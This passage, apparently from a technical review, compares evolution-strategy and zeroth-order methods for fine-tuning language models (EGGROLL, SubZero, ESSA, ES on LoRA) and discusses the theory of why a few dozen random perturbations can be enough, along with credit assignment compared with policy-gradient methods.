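On complete RWKV models, which are recurrent language models that use a fixed amount of memory per text, EGGROLL also generated 1,024 answers at once on each GPU, each with a different perturbation of the weights. GRPO fitted 64 answers on the model with 1.5 billion weights and 32 on the one with 7 billion. Software that serves many LoRA corrections at once already does the same kind of shared multiplication, so EGGROLL can also run on ordinary transformer models.

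### The approximate score function

In general, ES multiplies each reward by the score function, the gradient of the log of the noise's probability density. For standard Gaussian noise E, the score function is −E, and the minus sign cancels in the update, so ES multiplies each perturbation by its reward. Low-rank noise has no ordinary density over the space of matrices, because low-rank matrices occupy zero volume in that space. EGGROLL uses −E anyway, as an approximation.

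The approximation improves with rank because each entry of E is a sum of r independent products, and such sums approach a Gaussian distribution as r grows. At rank 1, each entry is the product of two Gaussian numbers, which is more often near zero and more often extreme than a single Gaussian number. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian and 6/r at rank r.

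Sarkar and colleagues prove that the gap between EGGROLL's average update and that of true Gaussian ES shrinks in proportion to 1/r as the rank r grows. The proof assumes that the entries of the factors A and B are independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero, with variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. The symmetry improves the rate from the usual 1/√r to 1/r. The proof also assumes that the reward is bounded. A right-or-wrong reward meets this condition, but the ordinary training loss does not, since a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

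The theorem covers the behavior as r grows but does not establish how large the error is at rank 1, the rank most people use. A separate theorem by Sarkar and colleagues covers fixed ranks as the number of weights grows.

### What rank 1 costs in practice

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out the error at finite ranks. If the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, the average update is exactly the gradient at every rank. Otherwise, the leading error specific to low-rank noise is proportional to σ²/r. They constructed a function of four weights on which rank-1 noise pushes the weights away from a maximum, while rank-2 noise pulls them towards it. They found no sign of this failure in a real model. In 16 by 16 blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, the average of 8,192 directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the true gradient at every rank they tested.

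Low-rank noise also adds very little randomness to the update. With N mirrored directions on an m by n matrix, and a reward that is locally a straight slope, the average squared error is

[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] / N

times the squared length of the true gradient. The term mn + 1 is the error of full Gaussian noise. At rank 1 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the extra term adds only 0.098%. EGGROLL therefore has nearly the same noise problem as ordinary ES. It can afford more directions, but each one is no more informative.

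In working notes on low-rank ES, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) identify rank, noise scale and population size as the settings that determine whether the method is effective and stable. Their algorithm divides by √r when it perturbs the weights but not when it updates them. The same step size α therefore produces steps about 2.8 times longer at rank 8 than at rank 1, so comparing ranks at a fixed α would mix up the effect of rank with the effect of longer steps.

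Kaya and Hashemi's experiments bear on all three settings:

- **Rank** had no reliable effect. On Countdown and GSM8K, rank 8 did no better than rank 1 within the margin of error, and each update took 12% to 25% longer.
- **Noise scale** mattered a great deal. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100% on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.
- **Population size** mattered less than the number of updates. Kaya and Hashemi replaced EGGROLL's mirrored pairs with a method called LOO-ROLL, which scores each direction once and subtracts the average score of the other members. With the same number of evaluations, and so twice as many directions per update, it did about as well as EGGROLL in 13 of 14 settings. It did much better when it used the saved evaluations for more updates. In about 29 hours, a 14-billion-weight model completed 523 updates instead of 200 and scored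 52.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 44.7% for EGGROLL.

The last result agrees with Ba and colleagues' finding that mirrored pairs do not help when each model generates its own answers. The comparison used EGGROLL's step size and noise scale for both methods, so tuning LOO-ROLL separately might widen the gap.

### SubZero: searching a random subspace

EGGROLL draws new thin matrices for every member, so over many members it explores all directions equally. SubZero, from *Zeroth Order Fine Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces*, keeps its thin matrices for many steps. For each m by n weight matrix, it generates two random matrices, U with m rows and V with n rows, whose r columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The perturbation is then

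E = UZVᵀ

where Z is a small r by r matrix of Gaussian numbers that the program draws afresh at every step. The rest follows MeZO, with E in place of ε. At rank 64, Z has 4,096 numbers, while a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million. After a set number of steps, 1,000 in the best-scoring setting, the program draws a new U and V.

The SubZero paper proves that the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the total number of entries in the Z matrices, not with the number of weights. However, the proof measures the noise against only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace. On average, a random subspace contains only r²/(mn) of the gradient's squared length, or 0.02% in this example, and the squared cosine similarity between an update and that part of the gradient averages 1/r². These two factors multiply to 1/(mn), the same as for MeZO. A SubZero step is therefore on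 average no better aligned with the full gradient than a MeZO step, and the paper's bound on the number of steps still grows in proportion to the number of weights.

The measured gains are correspondingly small. On OPT-13B, SubZero beat MeZO by an average of 1.9% across eleven tasks when tuning all the weights, and by 1.6% with LoRA. The paper highlights a 7.1-point gain on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, from 64.3% to 71.4%, but this was on CB, where it amounts to four of the 56 test questions. SubZero was more useful for prompt tuning, where OPT-1.3B scored 89.1% on SST-2, compared with 85.9% for MeZO and 90.7% for backpropagation.

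SubZero uses almost no more memory than MeZO, 2.690 GB compared with 2.683 GB on RoBERTa-large. An earlier random-subspace method that stores one large projection matrix used 23.8 GB. Making the columns of U and V perpendicular added less than 9% to the running time.

Keeping the same subspace for all 20,000 steps lowered accuracy at rank 128 to 68.6%, from 74.0% with a new subspace every 1,000 steps. Rank mattered less, with accuracy between 71.8% and 74.0% for ranks from 32 to 128 when the subspace changed every 1,000 steps.

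Newer methods change the subspace, the optimiser or both. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Learnable Low-Rank Subspaces* argues that random subspaces may stay misaligned with the directions a task needs. It introduces AdaSub-ZO, which uses forward passes to learn the thin matrices that define the subspace, and adds momentum. *SubZero+* (2026) keeps SubZero's random construction and makes the optimiser adaptive.

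### Evolution strategies on LoRA matrices

A more direct way to shrink the search space is to add a LoRA correction to each weight matrix and run ES on the entries of its two thin matrices. At rank 8 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 65,536 numbers to search. *Derivative-Free Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this with the fireworks algorithm, which scatters random candidates around good solutions, and with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which also adapts the covariance of its noise.

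CMA-ES samples candidates from a Gaussian distribution and uses their rankings to update the distribution's centre, overall size and covariance matrix. The matrix describes how much each parameter should vary relative to the others and which parameters should vary together. It has d² entries for d parameters. For 1,800 parameters that is 3.2 million entries, which is easy to store, but for 7 billion weights it would be about 5 × 10¹⁹.

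ES on LoRA matrices can only produce a correction of the chosen rank, however large the population. Sarkar and colleagues argue that this may be enough for training on reasoning tasks but not for pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The claim about supervised fine-tuning seems too strong, because developers routinely do it using LoRA with backpropagation.

### ESSA: searching only the singular values

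*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the search space much further. It first trains LoRA corrections on the attention matrices with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It then applies singular value decomposition to both thin matrices of each correction, which writes each matrix as a sum of r patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. ESSA freezes the patterns and runs CMA-ES only on the singular values.

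Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with four attention matrices each. Each attention matrix gets a rank-8 correction made of two thin matrices, which gives 28 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 1,792 numbers to search. Each GPU rebuilds the corrections for one candidate, runs the model on a batch of prompts and returns the reward. The GPUs exchange only a seed and a reward, which take 8 bytes per candidate.

Korotyshova and colleagues compared ESSA with several policy-gradient methods and with online DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. All methods except full GRPO started from the same supervised model and trained only LoRA corrections. The scores are percentages averaged over five seeds. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words.

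| Method | Numbers it trains | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | | 72.3 | 45.1 |
| Online DPO | millions | 81.8 | 55.9 |
| PPO | millions | 79.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO on LoRA | millions | 82.3 | 48.3 |
| ESSA | 2,000 to 4,000 | 86.7 | 55.5 |
| GRPO on all weights | 7 to 8 billion | 87.0 | 69.2 |

ESSA's lead over GRPO on LoRA is partly due to ESSA generating more answers. ESSA generated 489,600 answers on GSM8K and 1,764,000 on IFEval, while GRPO generated 184,320 and 122,880. In a separate GSM8K comparison at rank 8, where both methods used about 200,000 answers, ESSA scored 85.3% and GRPO 84.7%, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds.

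### Which part of ESSA matters

Korotyshova and colleagues also tried other optimisers on the same singular values, with 96 candidate evaluations per step.

| Optimiser | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES (the standard version of ESSA) | 86.7 | 70.6 |
| Plain ES, equal noise on every number | 89.3 | 73.6 |
| Augmented random search | 88.4 | 75.4 |
| Random search | 84.2 | 63.6 |
| MeZO | 82.6 | 47.2 |

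Plain ES and augmented random search, a relative of mirrored ES, both beat CMA-ES, so learning the shape of the noise isn't necessary here. Korotyshova and colleagues keep CMA-ES because it improves faster early on and needs less tuning. GRPO on the same singular values reached only 32% to 51% on MATH-500, depending on the rank, while ESSA reached 72.3% even at rank 2. Korotyshova and colleagues tried nine learning rates for GRPO at each rank, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the gap.

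ESSA gains little from the directions that supervised fine-tuning finds. After 37 steps on GSM8K, it scored 83.8% with those directions and 82.3% with random orthogonal ones. Final accuracy stayed between 69.9% and 72.8% when supervised training used anywhere from 5% to 100% of the data. Without any supervised training, ESSA improves the base model but doesn't reach the same accuracy.

### ESSA at 32 and 72 billion weights

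Korotyshova and colleagues measured how long Qwen2.5-32B took to reach 83.5% accuracy on MATH-500. On 128 GPUs, ESSA was 7.8 times faster than GRPO with LoRA. Going from 16 to 128 GPUs cut ESSA's time about tenfold but GRPO's only 2.6-fold.

An ESSA step took 236 seconds and a GRPO step 361 seconds, so faster steps account for a factor of 1.5 in ESSA's speedup. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from ESSA needing about a fifth as many steps. But each ESSA step generated 32,768 answers, compared with 4,096 for GRPO, so ESSA used roughly 1.6 times as many answers overall. The two methods spent nearly the same time generating answers because GRPO's fixed batch of 512 prompts left its 128 GPUs underused. Korotyshova and colleagues did not try larger batches for GRPO, which might have narrowed the gap. Slow reward models would also narrow it, since ESSA often has more answers to score.

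ESSA and GRPO performed similarly on harder mathematics. On the 32-billion-parameter model, ESSA's accuracy averaged 44.0% over six problem sets and GRPO's averaged 42.5%. Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, was 60.2% for both. On Qwen2.5-72B, average accuracy was 44.7% for ESSA and 44.5% for GRPO, and Pass@8 was 60.5% and 59.9%. ESSA ran the 72-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form on one GPU per candidate, while GRPO had to split the model across four GPUs. Storing the 32-billion-parameter model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16 lowered ESSA's MATH-500 score from 84.5% to 83.4%.

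Korotyshova and colleagues also tuned models on rewards from a second model that predicts human preferences. In training on helpfulness and safety, ESSA reached a higher reward than GRPO. But GPT-4o, as an independent judge, preferred each method's answers 12% of the time and called the rest ties, so the extra reward didn't make the answers noticeably better. In a separate helpfulness test, ESSA stayed closer to the supervised model. Its corrections moved about 57% as far as GRPO's, and the entropy (randomness) of its outputs rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while GRPO's rose to 1.97.

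### Low-rank noise or a smaller search space

The table compares the four methods on one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

| Method | Numbers the search can vary | Highest rank of the total change | Needs backpropagation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGGROLL, rank 1 | 16.8 million | 4,096 (full) | No |
| SubZero, rank 64, 20,000 steps | 4,096 at a time, with a new set every 1,000 steps | 1,280 | No |
| ES on LoRA matrices, rank 8 | 65,536 | 8 | No |
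| ESSA, rank 8 | 16 | 8, along fixed patterns | Yes |

Searching over fewer parameters makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. By Malladi and colleagues' formula, 96 random directions over ESSA's 1,800 parameters give an estimate whose squared length is about 20 times that of the true gradient within that space. For the same 96 directions over 7 billion weights, the factor is about 73 million. EGGROLL reduces this factor only by making a larger population practical.

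A smaller space can also leave out the changes a task needs. On IFEval, PPO, online DPO and ESSA all finished between 55% and 56%, while GRPO on all the weights reached 69.2%. The similar scores of three quite different optimisers suggest that the limit came from the LoRA corrections or from the supervised model the optimisers started from. On GSM8K there was no such limit, as ESSA came within 0.3 points of GRPO on all the weights.

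ESSA also loses part of the memory saving, because its first stage trains the LoRA corrections with backpropagation. EGGROLL needs no backpropagation at any stage and can train weights from scratch, as Sarkar and colleagues showed by pretraining a small model.

There is little evidence from direct comparisons. On Countdown, Korotyshova and colleagues found that ESSA beat EGGROLL and matched Qiu and colleagues' method, which searches all the weights. But Countdown favours a small search space, because a model that already knows arithmetic mainly has to learn a search procedure and an answer format. A task that requires more new knowledge would better test whether searching all the weights is worth the extra noise.

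## Why a few dozen random directions can be enough

Qiu and colleagues improved a model with 7 billion weights using 30 random directions per update. Classical theory predicts that such a search should make no real progress, because the number of evaluations it needs grows with the number of weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces this concern to work by Duchi and others in 2015. There are now several explanations for why fine-tuning works with so few directions, and they rest on different assumptions.

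### The worst case

Near the current weights, a step of −αĝ changes the loss by about

−α ∇Lᵀĝ + (α²/2) ĝᵀHĝ

where H is the Hessian, the d by d matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The first term is what the step gains from the slope, and the second is what it loses to curvature. If ĝ is the exact gradient and λ is the largest curvature in any direction, a step size of 1/λ lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2λ).

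On average, a step using an estimate from one random direction gains as much from the slope as a gradient descent step of the same size. But the estimate's noise also pushes the weights along every other direction, so the curvature term becomes about (α²/2) tr(H)‖∇L‖², where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. The best step size is then 1/tr(H), which lowers the loss by ‖∇L‖²/(2 tr(H)). If all directions are equally curved, tr(H) is dλ, and the method needs d times as many steps as gradient descent, or 7 billion times as many for a 7-billion-weight model.

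Averaging over N directions divides the curvature term by N. The optimiser can then take steps N times longer, but each step needs N times as many forward passes, so the total number of passes stays the same.

### Effective rank

The slowdown in this calculation is tr(H)/λ, which equals d only in the worst case. Malladi and colleagues call this ratio the effective rank and prove a convergence bound for MeZO that uses it in place of d. Their proof also assumes that the loss has no flat stretches except at its minimum.

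Suppose ten directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 7 billion have a curvature of one billionth each. The trace is 10 + 7 = 17, so the effective rank is 17. If the flat directions have a curvature of one millionth instead, the effective rank is about 7,010. So the effective rank is small only if few directions are steep and the billions of others are extremely flat. Studies that find "a few large eigenvalues and a bulk near zero" don't establish how near to zero the bulk is. MeZO's step counts are indirect evidence for a small effective rank, since the same 20,000 steps were enough for models with 13 billion and 66 billion weights.

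Dailey and colleagues give more direct evidence for evolution strategies. With z-scored rewards, the part of an update that lies along the gradient has an expected length of at most α, whatever the population size. The rest is noise, which is about 15,000 times longer for 7 billion weights and 30 models. They calculate the expected change in reward as

gain along the gradient − α² tr(Q)/(2N)

where Q holds the downward curvatures of the reward. The gain doesn't depend on N, so extra directions help only by shrinking the penalty. If the penalty cancelled the whole gain at N = 3, for example, a population of 10 would keep 70% of the gain, 30 would keep 90%, and 100 would keep 97%.

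To test this, Dailey and colleagues took checkpoints from the Sudoku run on Qwen2.5-7B and computed 30 independent updates at each of several population sizes. The average improvement rose with N and levelled off at about N = 30. Beyond that, the updates kept getting shorter, in proportion to 1/√N, without improving the model further, so most of each update at N = 30 was harmless noise.

The figure of 30 depends on the step size as well as the model. Halving the step size α halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a smaller population would be enough, over more updates. MeZO is the extreme case, with one direction per step and many thousands of small steps.

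### Curvature concentrated in a few directions

Liang and colleagues also propose that improvement in fine-tuning depends on a small set of steep directions, and that this set doesn't grow in proportion to the model. Many different perturbations would then work equally well, because only their components along the steep directions would matter. If improvement required the right sign along five directions, a random perturbation would have a 1 in 32 chance of qualifying, whether the model had a million weights or a billion. Thirty random perturbations would include at least one that qualified about 61% of the time.

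Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) had already shown, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, that tuning a small number of parameters, which a random projection maps onto all the weights, can work about as well as tuning the weights directly. This suggests that good solutions are so widespread in weight space that even a low-dimensional random slice contains one.

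Liang and colleagues tested their claim on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using GSM8K, science questions (ARC-C) and WinoGrande. For each setting, they scored 240 perturbed models on 320 fixed problems and calculated how much the best of N would improve on the original. With σ at 0.0003, this improvement leveled off at N of about 30 to 40, regardless of model size.

The flattening is weak evidence about the models, because the expected maximum of N random draws always grows more and more slowly as N increases, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models still improved, which is the more useful finding. Part of that improvement is luck, though, because the same 320 problems were used to select the best model and to measure its gain. If a perturbation changed the outcome on 10% of the problems, with gains and losses equally likely, the score would have a standard deviation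 of about 1.8 percentage points. The best of 30 such models would appear to gain 3 to 4 points without being any better.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the curvature of the smoothed GSM8K reward. By two measures, it was concentrated in fewer directions in larger models. This directly supports the hypothesis, but the estimate is itself noisy because it relied on 100 problems and random perturbations. They did not measure full Hessian spectra.

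Their other evidence comes from runs that went on too long. When they trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 100 GSM8K problems, the training reward rose, peaked and then fell, with both ES and GRPO. On Countdown, raising the population from 10 to 30 delayed and reduced the fall but did not prevent it. A toy problem with 128 weights, 16 with a curvature of 1 and the rest with 0.05, reproduces the pattern. The reward improves along the steep directions within a few steps, while noise builds up slowly in the flat ones.

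In the toy model, every direction with any curvature, however slight, eventually lowers the reward by about ασ²/(4N). This takes roughly 1/(αλ) steps for a direction with curvature λ, so flatter directions take longer. A low effective rank therefore limits the drop in reward much better in a short run than in a long one. Liang and colleagues suggest stopping early or reducing the noise as training proceeds.

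### Better models close to the pretrained one

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, looked at the neighbourhood of pretrained weights without running an optimiser. They define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises the model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

With σ at 0.005, this probability rose steadily with model size across the Qwen2.5 family. Most of the better models were specialised. A perturbation that helped with one task, such as arithmetic, often hurt another, such as chemistry, and this specialisation also increased with size.

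Gan and Isola turned the finding into a method called RandOpt, which samples thousands of perturbed models, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by voting. It makes no sequential updates. On 200 chips running in parallel, RandOpt brought a 7-billion-weight Olmo model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes. The single best model did much worse than the 50 combined. PPO, GRPO and ES also gained from voting, and reached about 79% on this task with 50 votes.

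It is less clear how much of this reflects new ability. Gan and Isola found that RandOpt raised a 3-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K by 31.3 points. Of these, 19.0 came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. *Neural Thickets* reports a similar mixture for GRPO.

Two later papers narrow the claim further. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that perturbing only the logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible next token, can recover the gains. Sampling, selecting and voting may therefore account for much of the gains without any special structure in the weights, although the paper doesn't rule such structure out. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K with 18 models, sampling 300 perturbations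 for each, keeping the best 20 and testing those on new problems. On average, only a fifth of the selected perturbations still beat the original model, and for six of the 18 models none did. For the three behaviours that only a narrow range of weights produces, the search found no improved version of any model.

Gan and Isola found many improvements at σ = 0.005, which is also hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' finding that perturbations at σ = 0.003 mostly made Qwen2.5 models worse. Differences in prompts and answer checking may explain part of this, since many of the gains came from format.

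Dailey and colleagues' runs kept improving even after almost every perturbed copy scored below the current model, so ES doesn't need better models nearby. A high density of better models explains why guessing works, but it explains at most the early part of an ES run.

### What the EGGROLL theorem implies

Sarkar and colleagues prove that the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. This condition arises because a Gaussian perturbation has a length very close to σ√d, so with a fixed σ the perturbed models lie further from the original as d increases.

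The theorem assumes that the score is smooth within some fixed distance of the current weights and doesn't grow too fast elsewhere. It also assumes that the lengths of the weight vector and the gradient stay bounded as d grows. If σ is about 1/√d, third derivatives still affect the average update. For larger σ, Sarkar and colleagues construct smooth functions on which the update diverges. The cause can be seen with a single weight x. If the score is ax + bx²/2 + cx³/6, its slope at zero is a, but the slope of the blurred score there is a + cσ²/2. With d weights, such errors can add up to the order of σ²d.

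This theorem shows that the estimate is correct on average over infinitely many perturbations. It doesn't bound how far an estimate from 30 perturbations can stray from that average, so it doesn't explain why 30 directions are enough. By Kaya and Hashemi's variance formula, 30 mirrored directions on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix give an error whose squared length is about 560,000 times that of the gradient.

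The language-model experiments also do not clearly meet the theorem's main condition. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and Qiu and colleagues' σ of 0.001 is 84 times larger. They used the same σ for every model, so the length of a perturbation grew from about 22 at 0.5 billion weights to 118 at 14 billion, whereas the theorem requires it to shrink.

Real weight vectors don't have bounded length either, but at a fixed σ a perturbation stays near 5% of the weight vector's length as models grow, which corresponds to the theorem's borderline case. The 5% figure assumes a typical weight of 0.02, which gives a 7-billion-weight model a weight vector with a length of about 1,700.

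The smoothness assumption causes a bigger problem. With greedy decoding and a right-or-wrong reward, a small enough change in the weights changes no tokens, so the score is flat around almost every point and its gradient is zero. If σ were as small as the theorem requires, the ES gradient estimate would also approach zero. The perturbations have to be large enough to change answers. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku runs, a σ of 0.001 worked and 0.0001 did badly, even though 0.0001 was closer to the theorem's conditions.

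### Population size as models grow

If the number of weights determined the population size needed, larger models would need larger populations. Ba and colleagues compared four population sizes on GSM8K with three Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the smoothed training reward after 300 updates.

| Weights | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | Gap between N = 16 and N = 64 | Gap as a share of the reward still missing at N = 64 |
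|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 | 0.0352 | 7.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.0051 | 3.3% |
| 3 billion | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.0030 | 3.1% |

The penalty for using a population of 16 models instead of 64 shrank more than tenfold as the model grew sixfold. A population of 8 was too small to train the smallest model at all, and the reward dropped from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300.

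Ba and colleagues conclude that the required population shrinks with scale. Part of the effect arises because larger models have less left to gain, as the last column shows. Measured that way, the gap halves between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and then barely changes. The comparison also covers only one task and one family of models. It is good evidence that the population needn't grow with d, but weaker evidence that it shrinks.

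Their explanation is that a small subset of the weight changes produces the improvement, and that larger models contain more such subsets. After training, they could undo most of the smaller changes with little loss of accuracy. However, the sizes of the changes don't point to a special subset. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest 7% of changes account for about 37% of the squared length of the total change, close to the roughly 35% expected from independent Gaussian numbers.

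Reported population sizes also differ because of the reward used. Cho and Han note that a single direction is enough with the smooth training loss, while right-or-wrong rewards often seem to need about 30. A coarse reward produces ties, which provide no information. If two perturbed models each have an 80% chance of solving each of 16 problems, independently, they get the same total about 18% of the time. Cho and Han derived a formula for the probability of a tie from the model's accuracy, the batch size and how often the two models succeed on the same problems. Across 12 configurations of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, its average error was 0.02. Large populations are therefore needed partly because scores are coarse, and a larger batch of problems can also make scores finer.

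### What pretraining contributes

Training from random weights looks very different. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a recurrent language model that predicts text one character at a time. It has six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and stores every weight as an 8-bit integer. Those dimensions imply at most several million weights, hundreds of times fewer than in the models that Qiu and colleagues tuned with 30 perturbations.

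Sarkar and colleagues varied its population from 2 to 1,048,576, always with 16 text sequences per step. Larger populations did better, and a population of 2, which corresponds to MeZO, did far worse. The best run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on the same batch size. (Uniform guessing would score 8, and large language models score around 1 or less.)

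The largest population took about 180 times the GPU-hours of the backpropagation run. ES can pretrain an integer network, which backpropagation handles badly because the network has no usable gradients. But the result doesn't show that ES is the better way to pretrain, because the baseline had a different architecture and used plain gradient descent, and both models were still poor at predicting text.

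Small populations can sometimes work even when the initial weights are random. Dailey and colleagues trained a 60,000-weight image classifier from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a population of 16. Recognising digits is far easier than modelling language, so the difficulty of what remains to be learned seems to matter more than the number of weights.

Gan and Isola's experiments suggest that RandOpt depends on pretraining. When it started from random weights, it scored near zero on Countdown at every model size. Among pretrained models, it failed to improve GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, gave small gains at 0.5 billion, and began to work well at about 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola then reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, perturbing the weights hardly changed the shape of the network's predictions.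 After pretraining on sine waves, straight lines, square waves and other shapes, different perturbations continued the same curve in different plausible ways, and some fitted a new straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the line almost perfectly, so perturbing the weights did not help.

Pretraining on varied data seems to leave a network with many useful behaviours that small weight changes can strengthen or weaken. A random perturbation of such a model produces a meaningful difference in score, and a few dozen score differences are enough to choose among the existing behaviours. A randomly initialised language model has no such behaviours, so its optimiser has to build them from a much weaker signal.

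If this account is right, small populations will work poorly for skills the model doesn't already have in some form. Gan and Isola leave that question open, but the gains they report level off at large population and model sizes. They suggest that further gains may require moving away from the pretrained weights, into regions where good solutions could again be too rare for random search.

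## Learning from one score for a whole answer

A few dozen scores may be enough to choose among a pretrained model's existing behaviours, but each score gives little information about any particular answer. If a model writes a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, makes an arithmetic slip at token 400 and earns a reward of 0, the reward doesn't indicate where the slip occurred. The credit-assignment problem is working out which of the 1,000 token choices to change.

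GRPO can't tell which token caused the error within a single answer. Every token gets the same advantage, so the 399 sound tokens before the slip become less likely along with the slip. Training on other answers to the same question corrects this. A harmless phrase appears about as often in right answers as in wrong ones, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. The slip appears mostly in wrong answers, so its decreases add up. PPO's value model is meant to speed this up by predicting the reward at every token, so that the advantage can drop where the answer goes wrong. Qiu and colleagues consider assigning credit to individual tokens difficult to get right and possibly unhelpful.

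ES assigns credit to weight changes rather than tokens. In a 7-billion-weight model, the 7 billion random changes in each perturbation share one z-score, although most of them had little effect on it. Averaging over perturbations separates the useful changes from the rest, as averaging over answers does for tokens in GRPO.

GRPO samples each token at random, while ES adds random noise to the weights once for each perturbed model, and with greedy decoding that noise determines the whole answer. A perturbation that makes the model more likely to check its arithmetic will tend to do so in all 200 of its Countdown answers, whereas in GRPO each check depends on separate random sampling. But ES loses detail by averaging the scores of all of a perturbed model's answers, while GRPO computes a separate advantage for each answer.

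### Noise that grows with the length of the answer

Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017 that this difference favours ES on long tasks. Both methods estimate a gradient by multiplying the reward R by the gradient of the log-probability of whatever they drew at random. For an answer of T tokens a₁ to a_T, the two estimates are

policy gradient: R × Σ ∇log p(a_t),  ES: R × ε/σ

where the sum runs over the T tokens. If the reward depends only weakly on any one token, and a good baseline removes the reward's average, the variance of each estimate is roughly the variance of R times the variance of the second factor. In the policy gradient, that factor is a sum of T uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows nearly in proportion to T. A 1,000-token answer gives about ten times the variance of a 100-token answer, and the optimiser needs about ten times as many answers for the same precision. The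 ES factor doesn't contain T.

The comparison assumes that the two methods explore to a similar degree, so that the rewards vary equally. It also leaves out two standard remedies that shorten the effective length of the task, discounting rewards that arrive long after an action and training a value model. Salimans and colleagues point out that both can bias the estimate.

They tested the claim on the Atari game Pong by varying how many frames each decision lasted, from one to four. This changed the number of decisions in a game up to fourfold, but ES learned about equally fast at every setting, in around 100 updates. However, ES sometimes needed more data than TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. On six simulated control tasks, it took between 0.3 and 7.9 times as many time steps as TRPO to reach the same final performance.

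The argument concerns how the noise grows, but ES starts with much more of it. Summed over all the weights, the variance of ε/σ is d/σ², which is 7 × 10¹⁵ for 7 billion weights and a σ of 0.001. The corresponding quantity for the policy gradient is T times the average squared length of one token's gradient. For the two to be equal at 1,000 tokens, one token's gradient would need a length of about 2.6 million, whereas developers routinely cap the gradient of a whole batch at a length of 1. For language models, the ES estimate is therefore far noisier at any realistic answer length, and ES can work only because most of its noise falls in directions that barely affect the reward.

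### Exploring over actions or over weights

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) derives bounds for exploring in weight space and in action space. The controller has d weights and acts for H steps, and each action consists of p numbers. The weight-space method tests a mirrored pair of changes to the weights. The action-space method runs the controller up to a random step, nudges that one action, and lets the controller finish. It uses the resulting total score to estimate how the action should have changed, then uses the controller's derivatives to convert this estimate into a change in the weights.

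To bring the average squared length of the gradient below a tolerance τ, the two methods need at most on the order of

weights: d²/τ³ samples,  actions: p²H⁴/τ⁴ samples

The first bound doesn't contain H, because the analysis assumes a fixed limit on the total reward, however long the task is. The second doesn't contain d, because the controller's derivatives are known exactly.

The experiments agreed with both bounds. In one, a network with 21,840 weights identified handwritten digits and was told only whether each answer was right. Exploring over actions did clearly better on this task, which involves a single decision. In the other, simple controllers with 16 and 102 weights steered a simulated swimmer and a running robot, respectively. Exploring over actions did better when the task lasted a few steps, and exploring over weights pulled ahead as it got longer, up to the 200 steps that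 Vemula and colleagues tested.

The bounds don't show which method is faster for a language model. With 7 billion weights, d² is about 5 × 10¹⁹, and with 1,000-token answers, H⁴ is 10¹². Ignoring the tolerance, the bound for actions is about 50 million times smaller than the bound for weights if choosing a token counts as a single number, as Vemula and colleagues counted the choice of digit. It is about 50 times larger if p is instead a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The analysis also assumes continuous actions, a deterministic controller and smooth rewards, whereas tokens are discrete and a right-or-wrong reward changes abruptly. Because these are upper bounds, a larger one doesn't prove that a method is slower.

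### What changes with a pretrained model

Both effects are probably smaller for a pretrained model than these formulas suggest. In weight space, the effect depends on the number of directions that change the reward. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model whose inputs are all duplicated. This doubles the number of weights, but ES behaves exactly as before once the user halves the step size and the noise variance.

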